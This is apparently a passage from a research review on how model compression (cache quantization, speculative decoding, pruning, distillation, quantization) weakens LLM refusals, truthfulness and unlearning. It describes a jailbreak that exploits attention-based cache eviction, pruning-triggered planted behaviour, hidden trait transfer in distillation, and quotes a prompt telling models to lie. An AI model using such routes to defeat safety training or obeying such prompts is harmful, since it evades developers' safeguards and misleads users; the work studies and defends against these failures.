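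Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute the way a model encodes refusal to its post-training recipe and not its architecture. For Qwen's cache problem, at least, the base model seems to matter more than the later training. Zhang compared models with the same reasoning training but different base models. The 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen collapsed with an 8-bit cache, while the one built on Llama, which has no key bias, scored 67.0% with an 8-bit cache and 68.4% with a 16-bit cache.

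Other models tolerate 8-bit floating-point caches well on ordinary tasks. Zhang found no clear loss in Phi-4, and *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that no task score of a 27-billion-parameter model changed by more than the variation between random seeds, though only 16 of that model's layers have a KV cache. The refusal losses in vLLM come from one unusually fragile model, so they are a reason to test this setting on other models but can't be used to estimate its effect on them.

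### Speculative decoding gives little warning

Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Xu and colleagues paired Qwen-2.5-7B with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model and compressed only the main model's cache. At 4 bits, the refusal rate on their set of direct harmful requests fell from 63.2% to zero.

Operators usually monitor how many proposed tokens the main model accepts and how fast the system runs. Acceptance fell from 38.8% to 23.5% and speed from 25.3 to 17.0 tokens per second. Xu and colleagues consider the lower figures plausible operating values, but an operator who knew the earlier ones might still have noticed the drop. At 3 bits, refusals were again at zero, but acceptance was 43.4% and speed was nearly normal, so an operator would have had less to notice.

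The starting figure of 63.2% is puzzling because Qwen refused 94.7% of these requests on its own, and speculative decoding should reproduce the main model's output under greedy decoding. Something in the set-up had apparently changed Qwen's refusals before any compression.

### Restoring the refusals

Because the weights are intact, an operator can repair the damage by changing the cache settings. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits reduced the share of refusals lost from 90.3% to 1.9%, a recovery of 97.8%, and used 7% more cache memory. Using a separate scale for each group of 64 channels instead left the loss at 88.2%. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, the smaller groups recovered 97% of the lost refusals, while protecting the first two layers recovered only 14%. Mistral-7B recovered 52%.

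Xu and colleagues' full procedure takes about 35 minutes of graphics-card time per model, and they report that PCR predicted the right direction of repair every time. This test is fairly easy to pass, since smaller groups usually reduce rounding error. The repairs did not always follow the published rule. For PCR values between 30% and 70%, the rule combines 16-bit storage for the most sensitive layers with smaller groups elsewhere, but the reported repair for Qwen-2.5-7B used only 16-bit storage, and the one for Yi-1.5-9B used only smaller groups.

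Protecting more layers can make the loss worse. Keeping Qwen's first three layers at 16 bits left a loss of 0.6%, while keeping the first four left 5.8%. An operator therefore has to measure refusals again after the repair.

### Dropping entries instead of rounding them

Servers can also shrink the cache by discarding the entries of some tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, and kept only the first four entries and the last 30%. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured with a phrase matcher, but with a trained classifier it was 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A person labelled the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. The model was still refusing but used stock phrases less often.

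The method may still weaken refusals. On 200 requests from the official HarmBench set, the classifier's own refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. The result may also depend on which entries the server drops. Chen and colleagues always kept the end of the prompt, where the harmful request stood. Many methods instead keep the entries that receive the most attention, and *AnchorKV* (2026) describes how a jailbreak can exploit this. The jailbreak's elaborate framing draws the model's attention, so the server discards the harmful words and leaves the model with too little evidence of harm to refuse.

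A related risk is that compression could disable a safety rule in a system prompt while the other instructions still work. Servers reuse system prompts across many requests, so their cache entries are an obvious target for compression. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that compression degrades some instructions more than others.

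## Experiments with pruning and distillation

Pruning permanently removes weights from a model, and distillation replaces the model with a different one, whereas discarding cache entries leaves the weights unchanged. A pruned model can lose refusals because the weights that produced them are gone. A distilled student may never have learned to refuse, or may lose that ability while it is trained to imitate its teacher.

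### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and, like round-to-nearest, ignores the inputs that those weights multiply. Wanda, a popular method that needs no retraining, scores each weight by its own size times the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

The second factor measures how large input *j* is across the calibration text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that feed each output. Suppose the weights are again 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, and the last input is ten times as large as the others. To remove half the weights, magnitude pruning drops −0.12 and 0.04. Wanda's scores are 0.70, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.40, so it drops 0.31 and −0.12 and keeps 0.04.

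SparseGPT, by two of GPTQ's developers, looks for the set of zeros that changes the layer's output least. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\mathbf{M}} \lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{X} - (\mathbf{M} \odot \mathbf{W})\mathbf{X} \rVert_F^2$$

where **M** holds a 1 for every weight that stays and a 0 for every weight that goes. Wanda's score gives a quick approximate answer to the same problem. In both methods, as in GPTQ, the calibration text determines which outputs count.

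Pruning that can zero any weight in a network saves little in practice. Von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, and its speed rose only from 41,498 to 42,337 tokens per second, with no change in file size. A stricter pattern called 2:4, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, reached 71,194 tokens per second because graphics cards can exploit it. But it leaves less choice about which weights to remove, and MMLU accuracy fell to 27.6%, compared with 40.6% for unrestricted pruning and 61.4% for the original model.

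### How concentrated refusal is in the weights

Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of the weights in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing but not much for ordinary tasks. Removing those weights raised the attack success rate from zero to more than 90%, while the models kept most of their other abilities.

Compression may affect those weights more often than chance would, even though it is not designed to target them. A pruning method calibrated on harmless text removes the weights that matter least for that text, and Wei and colleagues chose their 3% because those weights were not among the most important for such text.

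The concentration of safety behaviour in certain neurons seems to be a product of training, not a fixed property of language models. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to refuse without them. In four models from three vendors, this cut attack success by up to 90% for some attacks.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no such concentration in a model that reads images as well as text. It identified 30 components that seemed critical to refusal. At 50% pruning, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% when those components were targeted and 32.6% when random components were targeted. The experiment targeted components rather than individual weights, so it could have missed concentration on a finer scale.

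### When pruning increases refusals

Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights least important to refusal made the models slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, saw a similar effect from ordinary Wanda pruning. They put each of 225 malicious tasks into ten jailbreak templates and tested three 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting 2,250 prompts, before and after removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers.

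Llama 2 Chat refused more often as pruning increased to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of task. Vicuna also refused more often, while Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed. At 30%, Llama refused less often than the unpruned model. Neither perplexity nor MMLU accuracy changed sharply between 20% and 30%. Perplexity rose from 6.94 without pruning to 7.16 at 20% and 7.26 at 30%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.5% and then 47.0%. Two other scores fell more between 20% and 30%: the mathematics test GSM8K from 18.2% to 15.5%, and a test of finding answers in long documents from 52.0% to 48.7%.

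Hasan and colleagues counted a botched attempt at a malicious task as a successful jailbreak, so broken output cannot explain the extra refusals. Their explanation is that pruning sharpens the model's attention, which makes the jailbreak's pretext less distracting. But all 2,250 prompts were malicious, so the higher refusal rate could also reflect a general reluctance towards jailbreak-style text, like the one Kaya found in a 4-bit Llama.

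Their other tests add little evidence. With AdvBench requests in the templates, the original already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the best pruned version refused 5,706. They also tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the original, none against the version with 30% pruned, and 4 against the version with 40% pruned. They give a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09.

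Whether pruning raises or lowers refusals seems to depend on previous safety training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments that removed weights linked to harmful output. Refusals rose in models with alignment training and fell in models without it. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), similar pruning raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%. These experiments removed weights chosen for their effect on safety, so they provide little evidence about pruning that aims only to save computation.

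### What pruning does to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recomputed the refusal direction after compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing or adding a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. After quantization with AWQ or an 8-bit method, the new direction was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

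Pruning half the weights changed it much more. The table gives the similarity and the share of 100 AdvBench requests whose responses contained no refusal phrase, first without and then with an adversarial suffix.

| Build | Cosine similarity | Not refused, direct (%) | Not refused, with suffix (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, original | – | 16 | 9 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.351 | 17 | 13 |
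| Wanda, calibrated on harmless text | 0.539 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | – | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.732 | 1 | 4 |
| Wanda, calibrated on harmless text | 0.902 | 4 | 13 |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because pruning shifts the refusal direction. Their own results don't fit this explanation well, because in both models the Wanda build whose direction moved further was the safer of the two. They also ran the attacks only on builds whose direction had changed, so their comparison with quantization relies on earlier work, mainly by Hong and colleagues. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 even in quantized builds that had lost many refusals.

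Part of the shift may come from how they selected the direction, since directions taken from different layers or token positions can differ even without pruning. For each build, they tried many layers and token positions and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. In all three Llama-2 builds, the best direction came from a different token position than the original's, and in two it also came from a different layer. In the one pruned build where the layer and token position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.902.

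The effect of the calibration text is easier to interpret. At the same amount of pruning, the builds calibrated on refusals resisted adversarial suffixes better in both models, as one would expect if pruning on harmless text tends to remove weights that refusals need.

### Pruning in newer models

In some recent models, quantization is no safer than pruning. Von Rad and colleagues give both quantized and pruned models a combined safety score, which also counts over-refusal. A score of 100 means no change from the original model.

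| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wanda, half the weights | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84.4 | 86.8 |

In Llama, GPTQ lowered the safety score more than any of the pruning methods did. In Qwen, removing half the weights without a fixed pattern lowered it the most. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern lowered it less, even though it hurt accuracy more.

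Changes in general ability did not predict changes in safety in these results. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 19.5% when Wanda pruning removed half its weights, yet its safety score did not fall. Qwen's mathematics score fell only from 86.7% to 75.8%, but it lost nearly a quarter of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, including distilled models, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. However, with so few combinations, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant.

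Pruning may also cause damage more abruptly than quantization. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, behaviour changed sharply between 30% and 50% pruning with Wanda, while a 4-bit model gave genuine refusals 33.9% of the time and incoherent replies only 1.9% of the time. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) likewise describes gradual shifts under quantization and sudden ones under pruning. Test results at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave at 50%.

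Which weights are removed can matter as much as how many. At 30% pruning, the method in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) protected structures linked to refusal and achieved refusal rates up to 50% higher than a comparable method using the same amount of compute. Because the effect of pruning depends on which weights are removed, an attacker can plant behaviour that appears only after pruning, as in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025).

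Some operators temporarily prune a model while serving it. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Operators can make it faster by using even fewer, for example two-thirds of the usual number. Like cache rounding, this leaves the weight file unchanged. *SafeStart* (2026) describes weaker refusal as an overlooked side effect.

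### What a student learns from its teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes a reply *y* to each prompt *x* in a training set, and the student learns to give those replies a high probability by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Requests outside the training set add nothing to this sum, so a student trained only on mathematics and programming can score perfectly no matter how it responds to a request for help making a weapon.

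A student that could already refuse may also lose that ability, because distillation changes weights that are used for every kind of prompt. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that after distillation on harmless material, students from several model families became better at their tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template used in training made this loss of refusal worse. All the experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the size of the effect may differ when all the weights change.

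### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

DeepSeek distilled R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, into six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. According to DeepSeek's list of starting models, only the 70-billion-parameter model began from one with chat and safety training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the other five began from base models. It is therefore the only one of the six that allows a true before-and-after comparison of safety behaviour.

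Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The table gives the percentage of safe outcomes.

| Test | Starting model | Student (70B) | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIR-Bench, 5,694 harmful requests | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks, 377 requests | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Abuse of a code interpreter, 500 requests | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
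| Phishing conversations, 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model, Llama, on all four tests. On AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test, it was also less safe than its teacher, R1, so a partial shift towards R1's behaviour cannot explain those two results. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training. The student fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 96.8% for Llama, so it had not become more willing to answer prompts in general.

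The point at which the model refuses may also have changed. Zhou and colleagues observed that ordinary chat models usually refuse at once, while the R1 models refuse only if their reasoning concludes that the request is unsafe. The student's unsafe answers also tended to be more useful to the person asking than Llama's.

Tests in Chinese gave partly opposite results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students on multiple-choice questions about risky content and on questions that a model should decline. The 70B student identified risks less accurately than its starting model (82.6% against 87.4%), but it declined more questions (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave about half as many harmful replies (3.5% against 6.9%). The refusal percentages imply a set of 463 questions, so the student declined 12 more than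 its starting model.

For the other five students, the "before" model was an instruction-tuned version of the same base model that DeepSeek had not used as a starting point, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation. The student scored lower on risk identification in four of the six pairs, and all six students were worse at recognizing discrimination. Refusal rates differed by less than five percentage points in every pair.

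A student's apparent safety also depends heavily on the test. The 7B student gave harmful replies to 3.0% of the Chinese questions. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model succeeded on 65.8% of AdvBench requests and 79.8% of HarmBench requests. The tests used different questions, languages and judges, so none of these figures measures the model's overall safety.

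### Distilling refusals on purpose

Adding harmful requests to the training set to correct this omission can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three students on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail, where o1-mini itself gave unsafe replies 3.1% of the time.

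| Student | Unsafe before (%) | After all replies (%) | After simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across random seeds, while Llama's was not significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result (19.8%).

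The researchers attribute much of the loss of safety to the kind of refusal the students learned from. A judge model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline refusals, which discussed a sensitive subject while avoiding the harmful part. A student can copy the discussion without learning where the teacher would stop. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended safer than they began. The smaller training set may have helped by changing the students less, but that alone would not explain why Llama's unsafe rate fell to less than half its starting value.

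Even the successful students got worse in some way. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 70.4% to 61.5% after training on simple refusals. Gemma remained less safe than before, so cleaning the data did not fully solve the problem.

Other designs have worked better. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, students that learned from stronger models' written analyses of harmful requests resisted attacks much better, while a student trained on its own analyses improved only slightly. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered to refuse almost everything. The students learned to refuse, but showed no over-refusal on 805 harmless instructions. What a student learns from its teacher therefore depends on the replies and situations chosen for training as well as on how safe the teacher is.

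### Hidden traits and lost capabilities

Students can also acquire behaviour that is not visible in the training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiments of Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences contained no references to cats, but students trained on them sometimes named the cat as their favourite animal. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

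*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so that explanation is hard to check for the GPT models. If the effect extends to safety, filtering harmful text out of a teacher's replies would not be enough to protect the student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues did not measure how the transfer grows as the teacher becomes more compromised.

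Other evidence suggests that flaws pass readily from teacher to student. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), which covered neural networks more generally, found that students copied their teachers' mistakes disproportionately, and that this effect grew as training relied more heavily on the teacher.

Distillation can fail to pass on some of a teacher's capabilities, and sometimes this is useful. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a model, but a few steps of fine-tuning can often bring the capability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each model into a new network with random weights. The students relearned the lost material much more slowly than the unlearned models, and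 in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

This seems at odds with subliminal learning, where the student picks up more than the text shows. One difference is that Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights, while Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

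### Why testers can compare only behaviour

Quantization and pruning do not change the positions of the weights, so a tester can subtract the original model's weights from the compressed model's and study the error, as Kaya did by reversing and shuffling it. This is not possible between R1 and a distilled student with a tenth as many parameters or fewer. Even in two networks of the same size, weights in the same position need not correspond, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight file but not the output.

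Some students' weights can be partly matched to their teachers' weights. Von Rad and colleagues tested students made by pruning their teachers and then training the pruned models further, on up to 200 billion tokens. After that much training, the difference between a student's weight and the matching weight in its teacher no longer measures compression error. These students kept more than 90% of their teachers' scores on knowledge tests, but their safety scores fell to between 72 and 86.

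Comparing behaviour can also miss differences in how models respond to further training. Lee and colleagues trained two students to imitate a teacher that had never learned Korean. One student started from random weights and the other from a model that knew Korean. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the student that started from the Korean-trained model learned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the teacher. Similarly, two students could pass the same refusal test but differ in how easily a little fine-tuning would undo their refusals.

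## Truthfulness, and unlearned material that returns after quantization

Compression can change whether a model answers ordinary questions truthfully and whether it can recite text that its developer trained it to forget, and refusal tests do not measure either change.

A false answer can have several causes. Compression may have destroyed the fact. The model may never have learned it, and may output a made-up answer instead of "I don't know". Or the model may still represent the fact correctly, but the prompt elicits a false answer. Tests that only count false answers don't distinguish these causes.

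### What a model represents and what it says

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked original and quantized models to label simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, as true or false. The models also labelled negated statements and pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". The table gives the percentage of statements that Llama-3.1-8B labelled correctly, and the percentage of its free-text answers on TruthfulQA that were truthful. AQLM-PV is a 2-bit method that builds weights from learned codebooks, and the two versions use different codebooks.

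| Build | Plain | Negated | Joined by "and" | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.2 |
| AQLM-PV 1x16, 2 bits | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 59.7 |
| AQLM-PV 2x8, 2 bits | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 56.2 |

Most 4-bit builds of other models also stayed within a few points of their originals, but the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.8% to 73.7% accuracy on "and" statements. The GPTQ build of the same model scored 93.4%. Model size helped at 2 bits, where Llama-3.1-70B still labelled 94.8% of negated statements correctly.

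Fu and colleagues then told the models to lie, with openings such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies," and many answers became false. To test whether the models still represented the truth, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations just before each answer and tested it on a topic left out of its training. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was almost always right, with both honest and deceptive prompts, in the original and the 4-bit AWQ build. Lost knowledge therefore does not explain these false answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise separated true from false answers using the hidden states of three 4-bit chat models.

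A classifier of this kind shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues describe quantized models as very susceptible to misleading prompts, but the same prompts also misled the 16-bit originals, so the experiment does not show that quantization makes models more susceptible. Also, a model that lies when told to is following an instruction, whereas users are more likely to mislead a model by mentioning a false belief and asking what it thinks. The researchers leave that case to future work.

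### When TruthfulQA is too coarse

The 2-bit build whose accuracy on negated statements fell to chance lost only 3.9 points on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. If the original and a build differ on 10% of those questions, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 3 points, according to the formula from Zhuang and colleagues. The 4-bit builds lost 0.5 and 0.9 points, well below that threshold.

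The scoring also hides changes because it counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Only 27.5% of the original model's answers were informative, so more than half of its truthful answers must have contained little or no information. The 2-bit 1x16 build had almost the same truth rate, but 44.2% of its answers were informative. On the combined score, which multiplies the two rates, it scored 26.4 against the original's 16.5.

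The multiple-choice version showed more of the damage. The share of questions on which the model preferred the best answer fell from 38.6% to 30.6% in the 2x8 build. But this version can also mislead, since the score rose for the incoherent Qwen3-1.7B build described earlier. A TruthfulQA result needs to be reported with at least an informativeness rate and a test of plain facts.

### Invention and misplaced confidence

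*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and far more at 4 bits. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it rose from 53.6% to 98.8% on one set of programming tasks. That model was already unreliable before quantization, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) cites earlier experiments on Llama-2-Chat in which hallucination hardly changed at 8 bits but rose noticeably at 4 bits, in fields including biomedicine and finance.

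Invented answers do less harm if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy (this is unrelated to GPTQ's calibration text). *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that going from 8 to 4 bits cut a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 48.7% to 35.1%, while its average confidence in the chosen answer rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.3%. Averaging the 4-bit model's probabilities over four orderings of the options lowered its confidence to 39.1% and raised its accuracy to 47.7%. Disagreement between orderings predicted errors better than confidence from a single pass did.

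Larger models show related damage. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization often worsened both accuracy and calibration in eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found in 2024 that 4-bit GPTQ lowered the probability of the correct answer, most where the original model's confidence was already low. This fits the earlier account of small margins.

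Some systems decline to answer when confidence falls below a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), such a system kept its error rate below a 10% limit for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using a threshold set separately for each quantized model. A threshold set on the original model is not guaranteed to keep the error rate below the limit in its quantized versions.

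### How rounding can undo unlearning

Developers use unlearning, described earlier, to remove private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge from a model. The training usually minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where the first term penalizes remembering the unwanted material, the second penalizes damage to everything else, and α sets the balance. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes that text less likely than it was in a reference copy of the model. To avoid collateral damage, developers change the weights very little. A common benchmark uses a learning rate of 0.00001, while the ordinary training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003.

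Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization removes the change. If this happened to every weight, the quantized model would be the same as if unlearning had never been done.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, state that a change has to exceed the step to survive. That is too strong. Moving a weight from 0.34 to 0.36 is also a change of 0.02, but it crosses the boundary at 0.35, and the stored value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights lie evenly between the boundaries, a change δ smaller than the step Δ alters the stored value with probability

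$$P = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}$$

which is 20% here. So four-fifths of such changes vanish and the rest become five times too large. At 8 bits the step is about one-sixteenth as big, or 0.00625, and a move of 0.02 always changes the stored value.

### How much comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with two collections, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The 7-billion-parameter models had first been fine-tuned on the material. The table gives results for the novels under plain rounding. The scores measure word overlap with the true text or answer, and "retained" refers to related material that the model should still know.

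| Model | Bits | Recites novels | Answers about novels | Answers about retained material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 16 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Before unlearning | 4 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 4 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| NPO with retain term | 16 | 0.4 | 13.4 | 58.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 8 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 50.5 |
| NPO with retain term | 4 | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 |

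At 4 bits the NPO model reproduced the novels again, while its score on retained material fell slightly, so a general recovery of ability can't explain the change. Averaged across both collections and the methods with a retain term, models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at 16 bits and 83% at 4 bits. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as plain rounding. Gradient ascent without a retain term still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because it had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

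The percentages depend on whether the recitation scores are compared with the 16-bit or the 4-bit version of the model from before unlearning, because 4-bit rounding makes that model recite less too. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives 54% for the news articles, which matches the scores divided by the 16-bit version's score. Dividing the same scores by the 4-bit version's score gives 92%.

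Wang and colleagues also offer a different explanation. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow valley of the forgetting loss, where a small move in almost any direction undoes the forgetting. If rounding changes the weights **W** by **ε**, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\mathbf{W}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}) \approx L(\mathbf{W}) + \mathbf{g}^{\mathsf{T}}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

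where **g** is the slope and **H** the curvature. When they moved the weights in random directions, the forgetting loss rose much more steeply than the loss on retained material. This helps with a gap in the small-update argument, since rounding makes the update noisier but does not shrink its average when weights lie evenly between boundaries. A control like Kaya's, with random noise of the same size as the rounding error, would help to separate the two explanations. If the valley is the main cause, the noise should bring the material back too.

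Other researchers have not always seen the material return. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this failure, but the standard models in the study hardly showed it. With gradient ascent and a retain term, recitation of the novels was 0.00 at both 16 and 4 bits, while the score on retained material fell from 68.7 to 53.8. In Khan and Sohel's *DurableUn* (2026), forgotten answers came back when the researchers simulated 4-bit rounding of small add-on matrices, but not when they merged those matrices into the model and quantized the result. Whether the material returns evidently depends on both the training method and how the quantized model is produced.

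*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes a stricter test that treats each quantizer as a separate attack. Better answers about forgotten material count as recovery only if answers to matched control questions do not improve by a similar amount.

### Unlearning designed to survive quantization

An obvious remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, does this by raising the learning rate about tenfold and updating only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted material. Wang and colleagues instead round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding, and freeze the layers that matter less for forgetting. The table compares the two methods on the news articles at 4 bits. Both use gradient ascent with the same kind of retain term.

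| Method | Recites articles | Answers about articles | Answers about retained material |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Never trained on the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both methods bring the forgetting scores close to those of a model that never saw the articles, but both lose retained knowledge. SURE can also do wider harm, as in one version for the novels, where the model's general trivia score fell from 6.7 to zero and its TruthfulQA score dropped sharply. Khan and Sohel's resistant method loses even more retained knowledge, with accuracy on retained questions of about 4.5%, compared with 52% for ordinary gradient ascent.

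Abitante and colleagues used LoRA at a high learning rate and merged its added matrices into the weights before quantizing. For NPO on the novels, this cut recitation at 4 bits from 41.2 to 20.3 and raised the retained score from 50.2 to 58.1. On the news articles, the LoRA models often forgot little even at 16 bits, so quantization had little forgetting to undo.

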